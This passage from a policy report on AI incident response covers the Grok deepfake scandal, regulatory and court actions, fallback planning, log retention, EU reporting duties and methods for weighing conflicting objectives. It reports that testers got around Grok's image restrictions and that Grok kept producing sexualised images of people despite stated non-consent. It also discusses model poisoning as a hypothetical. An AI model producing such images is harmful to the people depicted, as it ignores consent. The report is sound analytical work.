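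Outside testers continued to get past Grok's new restrictions. On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter photos with the edit button. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tried prompts saying that the person in the photo had not consented or would feel humiliated. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 per cent) and, five days later, for 29 of 43 (67 per cent), according to figures reported by the security company Malwarebytes. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so a stricter filter was feasible without closing the tool.

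### What regulators objected to

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada objected to the delay and the lack of preparation. X had assessed the privacy risks of an older image model but did not update that assessment for the new one until March 2026. xAI had rated the occasional creation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk and had never separately assessed the @Grok account, although its replies were public. The commissioner recommended suspending the image tool on every product until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies declined, saying their new safeguards made a suspension unwarranted, but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports.

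The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risk before it launched the feature, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists gender-based violence among the risks at issue. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Ireland's data protection authority is separately examining whether X should have carried out an impact assessment under the GDPR, according to The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority opens investigation into AI-generated deepfakes on Musk's X*.

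The companies' main defence is that users are responsible for what they ask for. Both told the Canadian commissioner this, and xAI has used a similar argument against Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is suing over sexualised images of her. Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker’s lawsuit* reports that xAI also argues some of the images could not breach her privacy because viewers would recognise them as obvious fiction. Holding users responsible is somewhat convincing when a user works hard to defeat a sound filter, but much less so when reporters could say outright that the person had not consented and still get the picture.

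An Amsterdam court rejected the defence in March because xAI controls what Grok can do. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that xAI's lawyers had argued that its safeguards made non-consensual sexual images impossible, and that nobody could guarantee this completely. On the day the companies sent their denial, the Dutch charity Offlimits made a sexualised video from one photo of a real person. The court ordered xAI to stop making sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and ordered X to stop offering Grok while violations continued. Each defendant that disobeyed would face a penalty of €100,000 a day.

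### The outcome so far

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (OECD, 2026) indicates that some bans ended after xAI added safeguards.

Most regulators have been slower. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation in January and had not reached a decision by mid-October. It cannot investigate images made in the separate app because of a gap in how UK law covers chatbots, but it did persuade the company to add restrictions there. The EU investigation was still open on 3 December. The Canadian commissioner considers the complaint justified and unresolved but cannot fine the companies or order them to act.

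In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February, over Grok images on 23 November. They were the first states to do so, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*. The company says that classifiers screen both prompts and images and that it reports offenders to the police. Minnesota's ban on apps that undress people in images took effect on 1 August, and xAI has since failed to block it, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The EU's ban has applied since 2 December.

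A better first response on 28 December would have been for xAI to switch off edits of real people everywhere while it repaired the filter. Removing the edit button alone would not have been enough, because users could already ask the @Grok account to edit photos. Failing closed would have done users little harm, because the button was five days old and nobody's health or income depended on editing photos of real people.

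### When people depend on the system

Shutting down a system does much more harm when it pays benefits or decides which patients a doctor sees first. Galinkin argues that the response should match the severity of the harm. After a crash, a company might suspend its self-driving cars or limit where they can go. A court could drop a discriminatory sentencing tool and let judges decide as they did before. A photo-cropping tool biased towards certain faces might keep running while engineers repair it. In each case the operator should already have decided what it will do instead if it has to withdraw the system.

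Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day. Its AI system approves 750 and refuses 250, and staff can decide 200 by hand. An attacker has poisoned the model so that it wrongly refuses claims from one ethnic group. If the office shuts the system down, the queue grows by 800 people a day, and after five working days 4,000 people are waiting for money. If the office lets the approvals through and sends only the refusals to staff, the queue grows by 50 a day, to 250 over the same period. This partial response suits an attack that causes false refusals, but it would be a mistake if the attacker had made the model approve fraudulent claims, because the office would keep paying them.

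A shutdown that treats everyone alike can harm some groups more than others. If 10 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of another claim a benefit, the same delay affects twice as large a share of the first group. Claimants without savings run out of money first. A telephone line that replaces a website may shut out deaf people and those who don't speak the official language. Manual decisions can also be biased, so an office that withdraws a discriminatory model should keep measuring the gap in approval rates between groups while staff make the decisions.

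The 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London, shows the problems a fallback has to cope with. On 3 June, criminals locked the company's computers. No AI system was involved, but a hospital that suddenly loses its triage model would have similar problems. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Staff could not match blood to patients at the usual speed, so they used type O, which is safe for most people. This used up stocks, and the national blood service appealed for donors. Relying on type O was riskiest for the roughly 8 per cent of people with O-negative blood, who can receive no other type. In 2025, King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to one patient's death.

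A manual fallback therefore has to provide several things in advance:

- **Capacity for urgent cases.** Staff need an agreed order of priority, based on need and not on who complains first.
- **Information without the system.** Recent patient lists, rules and contact details must exist on paper or on separate computers.
- **People who can decide.** Employees who have only ever confirmed a machine's suggestions need practice at doing the work themselves.
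- **Supplies for the substitute method.** The Synnovis case shows that a safe workaround can exhaust something else.
- **Access for everyone.** The office needs interpreters, an alternative to the telephone and a way to reach people at home.
- **A record of each decision.** Staff must later enter it in the system, and the person affected may want to challenge it.

Staff capacity usually limits how much of a service can continue without the automated system. An organisation that automated a service to save money no longer employs the people who used to provide it, so it may be able to handle only the most urgent tenth of cases manually. It should work out before an attack which cases these would be.

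### Keeping logs

Investigators need to know what the system received, what it produced, which version was running and whose account was involved. Keeping these records can conflict with the GDPR's limits on how much personal data an organisation may hold and for how long.

The Grok case shows the problems caused by having too little information. When the Canadian commissioner asked xAI how many harmful images showed adults and how many showed minors, the company could not say for the separate app because it had no reliable way to count them. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* describes Oregon's allegation that more than 90 per cent of xAI's 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation were at first unusable because they lacked basic details such as location.

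On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to retain all internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026, according to Dawn's *Grok to offer image generation only to paid subscribers after backlash*. An order that broad can preserve evidence against the company, but it can also preserve personal data about users and the people in Grok's pictures.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires automatic logging and makes providers and deployers keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties start on the postponed dates. The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping logs. Six months may be too short for slow attacks. If the bank's poisoned model went into use in March and staff noticed in October, the bank would have lost the logs from the first weeks of the attack if it had kept them only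 for the minimum period.

An organisation can remove some of the conflict by splitting its logs. The bank can keep the time, model version, decision and a code for the applicant for two years, and delete the application's full text after six months. A separate team holds the list that links codes to names. When staff suspect an attack, they freeze deletion only for the affected period. If the bank handles 10,000 applications a month and the attack lasted two months, the freeze covers 20,000 files instead of a full year's 120,000. The bank should also record the reason for the freeze and when it ends. Similarly, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked X and xAI to monitor regularly for new deepfakes in a way that protects privacy.

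This arrangement weakens some investigations. If the bank has deleted an old payslip, investigators can't find an instruction hidden in it from the code and decision alone. The bank has to choose how much of that evidence to give up before it knows what the next attack will look like.

Responding to an attack can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A bank that overwrites the poisoned model with February's version destroys the best evidence, so it should copy the model and its training data first.

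### Reporting duties and deadlines

Three EU laws may require a report after an attack. The shortest deadline is in the NIS2 Directive, a 2022 law on the cybersecurity of essential and important organisations such as hospitals and energy companies.

| Law | Who must report, and to whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days at most; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
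| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation that controls the data, to the data protection authority and sometimes to the people affected | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours where feasible; people at high risk must hear without undue delay |
| NIS2, Article 23 | The essential or important organisation, to the national cyber response team or authority | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report one month after that notice |

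Article 73 has little practical effect so far because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those do not apply yet. Once they do, a deployer that discovers a serious incident will have to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

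Banks follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act instead of NIS2's reporting rules. They must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The Commission's version of the planned package to simplify the EU's digital laws would extend the GDPR reporting deadline to 96 hours and require reports only of breaches that put people at high risk.

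An attack that causes discrimination must be reported under the AI Act if it leads to a breach of equality law and the provider establishes that the system caused the breach or probably did. In draft guidance from September 2025, the Commission gave discriminatory recruitment and credit scoring as examples of serious incidents. The GDPR requires a report only if the attacker also destroyed, altered, disclosed or gained access to personal data. Changing real people's incomes in the training data would meet that condition, but adding invented people might not, even though both can make the model refuse the same applicants. Under NIS2 or the banking law, 130 wrongly refused loans may be too few to require a report.

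Privacy breaches are easier to classify. If an attacker extracts applicants' records from a bank's model, the bank has 72 hours to report the breach, unless a risk to those people is unlikely. Membership inference is a less clear case. An attacker who learns that a person was in a hospital's cancer data has obtained sensitive information without permission, so the hospital should probably report it. But the hospital may never notice the attack, because it consists of ordinary queries.

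Misuse can fall outside all three laws. Nobody broke into Grok to make the images, so there was no security breach to report under the GDPR, even if the images themselves were unlawful. An image tool is not normally a high-risk system, and NIS2 mainly covers attacks on networks and the services that run on them. The duty for general-purpose models might apply if the image tool counts as part of one.

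The deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, which benefits organisations that do not look for one. A bank that measures its approval gap every month will discover the poisoning and have to report it, while a bank that tracks only overall accuracy may see a one-point drop, put it down to chance and report nothing.

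## Ways to decide when objectives conflict

There are four main methods for deciding which objective should give way when an organisation cannot protect them all, a question that reporting deadlines do not settle. The organisation can add up weighted scores, set a minimum for each objective, rank the objectives in a fixed order, or judge case by case whether the harm is proportionate to the benefit. These methods can lead to different choices even when everyone agrees on the facts.

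Suppose the fictional bank is choosing between two filters against fraudulent loan applications. It tests both on 8,000 honest applicants from group A, 2,000 honest applicants from group B and 100 fraudsters.

| | Design X | Design Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters stopped | 90 | 80 |
| Honest people wrongly blocked in group A | 80 (1%) | 120 (1.5%) |
| Honest people wrongly blocked in group B | 80 (4%) | 40 (2%) |
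| All honest people wrongly blocked | 160 | 160 |
| Group gap | 3 points | 0.5 points |

X stops ten more fraudsters. Y spares 40 people in group B but blocks 40 more in group A.

### A weighted sum

The bank can give each objective a weight and choose the design with the highest score:

score = a × fraudsters stopped − b × honest people blocked − c × group gap in points

If the bank ignores groups, c is zero and X wins by 10a, whatever the weights a and b. If the bank counts the gap, X's lead is 10a − 2.5c. Y wins if c is more than four times a, meaning the bank would rather miss four fraudsters than let the gap grow by one point.

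This method suits utilitarians, who judge a decision by its total benefit to everyone affected. In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) describe it as one of five ways to settle such conflicts. They like that it gives organisations a numerical procedure that can reflect their own policies, but warn that the weights can be subjective and that a commitment such as equality is hard to express as a number.

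The people who set the weights may also misjudge what matters to others. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, people who do not receive welfare benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when researchers reward them for a realistic guess. Managers who have never had an application wrongly blocked could in good faith set c too low.

Even with better weights, a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on another. A filter that stopped enough fraud could block everyone in group B and still get the highest score.

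### A floor for each objective

The bank can instead set a minimum for some objectives, reject every design that falls short, and choose the best of the rest:

maximise fraudsters stopped, subject to group gap ≤ 1 point

X has a gap of 3 points, so the bank chooses Y. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) defends a mixed version, in which an institution maximises a weighted sum of benefits minus harms within the limits of law, rights, safety, its duties to clients and its own policy. It rules out any decision that breaks a limit, however great the benefits. Accountable authorities approve the weights, which must not stay hidden inside the model.

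Critics can reasonably ask why the cap is 1 point, since the bank would choose X if it were 3. The law gives little guidance on where to set the cap because, as Teichmann points out, the EU AI Act has no numeric threshold for acceptable bias or loss of privacy.

Numerical measures can also leave out important factors. In *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of differential privacy, which may measure how likely it is that someone can single out a person in a dataset, but not how sensitive that would be.

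A design can meet the cap on the gap between groups without helping anyone. A filter that wrongly blocks 2 per cent of both groups has no gap, but it blocks 200 honest people instead of 160, so the bank also needs a cap on the total number of honest people blocked. The bank could also reject Y by chance, because in a test of this size a design with a true gap of 0.5 points would show a gap above 1 point about one time in 14.

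Hilde Weerts objects to relying on such measures at all. In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, she argues that preventing discrimination means dealing with its deeper causes, not adding some optimisation afterwards. That is a good reason not to treat a cap as proof of fairness. But a bank under attack has to act before those causes are dealt with, and a cap at least limits the damage.

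### A fixed order of priority

If the bank ranks its objectives, it chooses the design that does best on the first and looks at the second only to break a tie. If stopping fraud comes first, it chooses X. If blocking as few honest people as possible comes first, the designs tie at 160, and the bank chooses Y if its second objective is to keep the gap small.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) supports giving some objectives priority when they conflict with others. It separates objectives that compete on equal terms from vetoes, such as safety or legality, which an AI system should enforce before it pursues anything else. It proposes judging such a system by whether the veto holds under pressure, not by its average helpfulness. The philosopher John Rawls similarly ranked basic liberties ahead of economic gains.

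Strict rankings produce absurd results when the top objective is a matter of degree. If stopping fraud comes first, the bank must prefer a filter that stops 91 fraudsters and blocks 800 honest people in group B over one that stops 90 and blocks 80. If keeping the gap small comes first, the best filter is one that blocks nobody, because its gap is zero. A veto avoids this by applying only past a certain point, which makes it equivalent to a floor.

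Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues criticise a cruder version, in which an organisation follows the most important objective and may choose that objective by cost or convenience. They call this a winner-takes-all approach and associate it with "ethics washing". A ranking that the bank publishes in advance is harder to abuse, and staff can apply it in minutes.

### A judgement of proportionality

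The bank can also decide each case on its facts, much as courts do when they apply the legal test of proportionality. Teichmann defends a related rule from safety engineering, under which a provider keeps reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues take a more detailed version from medical ethics, where one principle may override another only under six conditions:

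1. There is a stronger justification for the favoured principle.
2. Overriding the other principle has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally preferable alternative exists.
4. The infringement is as small as the purpose allows.
5. The decision-makers keep the harmful effects to a minimum.
6. They treat everyone affected impartially.

Suppose the bank wants to use X and accept the wider gap. Tests indicate that X would stop ten more fraudsters, so it meets the second condition. It probably fails the third, because the bank could ask the 250 people whom X flags for one more document instead of refusing them. Most of the honest applicants among them would then spend an extra hour applying but still get the loan. If no such alternative existed, the decision would depend on how much harm each fraud does and how badly a wrongly blocked applicant needs the money.

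This method uses more of the relevant facts than the others, but its results are hard to predict. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues note that developers can apply the same six conditions and reach different conclusions. A utilitarian would probably choose X, which stops more fraud and blocks the same number of people. Someone who puts the worst-off group first would choose Y, because it halves the number of people wrongly blocked in group B.

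AI development largely lacks the shared goals, long professional history and ways of holding practitioners to account that medicine has. The bank would also be judging a case in which it gains from stopping fraud and other people bear the burden.

### What changes during an attack

Now suppose a criminal gang sends 1,000 fraudulent applications instead of 100, and each filter stops the same share as before. X stops 900 and Y stops 800, while the figures for honest applicants do not change.

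| Method | Choice with 100 fraudsters | Choice with 1,000 fraudsters |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum that ignores groups | X | X |
| Weighted sum in which one point of gap counts as much as ten fraudsters | Y | X |
| Floor, with a gap of at most 1 point | Y | Y |
| Priority to stopping fraud | X | X |
| Priority to blocking fewer honest people, then to a smaller gap | Y | Y |
| Proportionality | Depends on the alternatives and the harm | The case for X is stronger, and staff have less time to judge it |

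With the second weighted sum, how well the bank protects group B depends on the gang's behaviour, because the same gap counts for less in comparison when there is more fraud. One can defend that result, since missing 100 extra frauds is worse than missing ten, but it leaves honest applicants worse off because of what the gang does.

The bank can get some of the flexibility without this weakness by fixing a lower floor in advance. It might allow a gap of up to 3 points for one week, if a named director agrees, and require extra checks for the people the filter blocks. Staff could then use X during a large attack, and the bank would judge proportionality beforehand, when there is time to consult people from group B.

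### The Pareto front

Before the bank accepts any trade-off, it should check that the trade-off is real. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of available designs that no other available design dominates, so switching from one of them to a design that is better on one objective means doing worse on another.

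Which designs are on the front depends on which objectives the bank counts. If it counts only fraudsters stopped and honest people blocked, X dominates Y, because X stops ten more fraudsters and blocks the same number of honest people. If it also counts the group gap, both designs are on the front. An organisation that leaves out an objective can therefore reject the design that protects that objective without noticing that it made a choice.

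A weighted sum cannot select some designs on the front. Suppose design Z stops 83 fraudsters and wrongly blocks 1.3 per cent of group A and 2.8 per cent of group B, again 160 people in total, with a gap of 1.5 points. Z scores higher than X only if c is more than 4.67 times a, and higher than Y only if c is less than three times a. No weights satisfy both conditions. A bank that wants this compromise can select it by capping the gap at 2 points.

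Suppose the engineers then collect more examples from group B and retrain X. The new design still stops 90 fraudsters and blocks 1 per cent of group A, but it blocks only 2.5 per cent of group B. It dominates both X and Z, so anyone who had accepted X to stop 90 fraudsters would have needlessly harmed 30 people in group B. Y stays on the front because its gap is smaller. If the bank keeps its 1-point cap, it will still choose Y, but it now knows that the cap means missing ten more frauds and wrongly blocking 30 more people.

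*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that many conflicts between objectives arise because developers apply a protection uniformly, as when noise added for privacy obscures small groups' data. It suggests that developers can often reduce these conflicts by modelling cause and effect and adding the protection only where identifying information flows. This is an argument for a research programme, and the benefits may not appear in every system.

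With this check, engineers can compare only the designs that somebody has built, and the search takes time and money. The ICO asks organisations to consider techniques that need a proportionate amount of effort. A design on the front can also be unacceptable, such as a filter that blocks nobody or one that blocks everybody.

### Documentation and sign-off

Assessment schemes differ in how they combine the objectives. *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (2024) examines twelve of them. The few that use a numerical rule take the highest risk score, average the scores, or add some and subtract others, and none changes the weights to suit the system's use. If a filter scores 1 out of 5 for security risk, 1 for privacy risk and 4 for fairness risk, taking the highest score gives 4, while averaging gives 2 and hides the high fairness risk.

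The assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, avoids a single formula. Assessors consider six areas, including fairness, data protection, security and human control. They rate how much protection the system needs in each one, according to the damage a failure could do, and set aside the areas with a low need. For the others, they decide whether the remaining risk is negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. Three rules then determine the result:

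- If the remaining risk in any of these areas is unacceptable, the system fails.
- If a risk is more than negligible, the organisation must show that it could hardly avoid the risk without making another one worse, and must justify its priorities. Otherwise the system fails.
- If all the risks are negligible, the system passes.

The catalogue starts with a minimum standard, then applies something close to a Pareto check, and ends with a reasoned judgement. It also calls for an authority inside the organisation to confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risks. Each assessment sets its own thresholds, so two assessors could disagree about what counts as unacceptable.

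The ICO's guidance for systems that process personal data tells organisations to identify trade-offs when they design or buy a system, look for technical ways to reduce them, and have an independent process for approving the final decision. Organisations should record the method, the options they rejected and the reasons for their priorities in enough detail for an auditor to check. Senior managers cannot leave all this to engineers. The ICO's *Governance and accountability in AI* adds that senior managers should sign off the outcome of each data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to people's data.

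Organisations should also be ready to halt a system if they cannot find a balance that complies with data protection law. If a high risk remains, they must consult the ICO before processing the data. A buyer that cannot tell whether a supplier's system would comply should choose a different one.

Smaller schemes include similar steps. In the University of Groningen's *Fair Algorithms* checklist, the director, project manager, data analyst, and privacy and security officer discuss whether the risks are acceptable and write down their findings.

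For the fraud filter, a useful record could fit on one page. It would give the figures for X and Y in normal conditions and under attack, explain the 1-point cap, list the other designs the engineers tried, and name the director who accepted ten more missed frauds. It would also specify who may relax the cap in an emergency and when the relaxation ends.

### How organisations decide in practice

Many organisations do not weigh conflicting objectives. In their earlier catalogue of tensions, Sanderson and colleagues warned that developers may settle conflicts haphazardly by letting one principle dominate. The city of Rotterdam told the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

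A written warning does not always change the decision. The Dutch agency COA tested GeoMatch, an algorithm that helps decide where in the country refugees with permission to stay should live. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* quotes an internal report saying that some of the variables created "a high risk of discrimination", but the pilot still went ahead.

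Amsterdam tried much harder. Its Smart Check model was a defence against false claims, much like the bank's filter, and picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
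|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly. It gave some training records more weight, which nearly closed that gap but widened the gap on the fourth measure. The change also put full-time parents, a group the city had not checked, at a greater disadvantage.

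The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city also described its bias analysis in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register and promised there to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

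The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, objected. The city dropped age and several other variables in response to its feedback, but in March 2022 the committee called for an end to the project. It argued that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city treated fairness as a minimum standard that better engineering could meet, while the Participation Council considered whether building the system at all was proportionate. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month the city had planned to start it.

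In the live pilot in 2023, the model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. In November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center, he later explained that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias.

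The decision protected people from a faulty model. The city could make it only because staff had measured the results by group and a named official had the power to act on them. But the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city had not held the old process, which was also one of its options, to the standard that ended the pilot.
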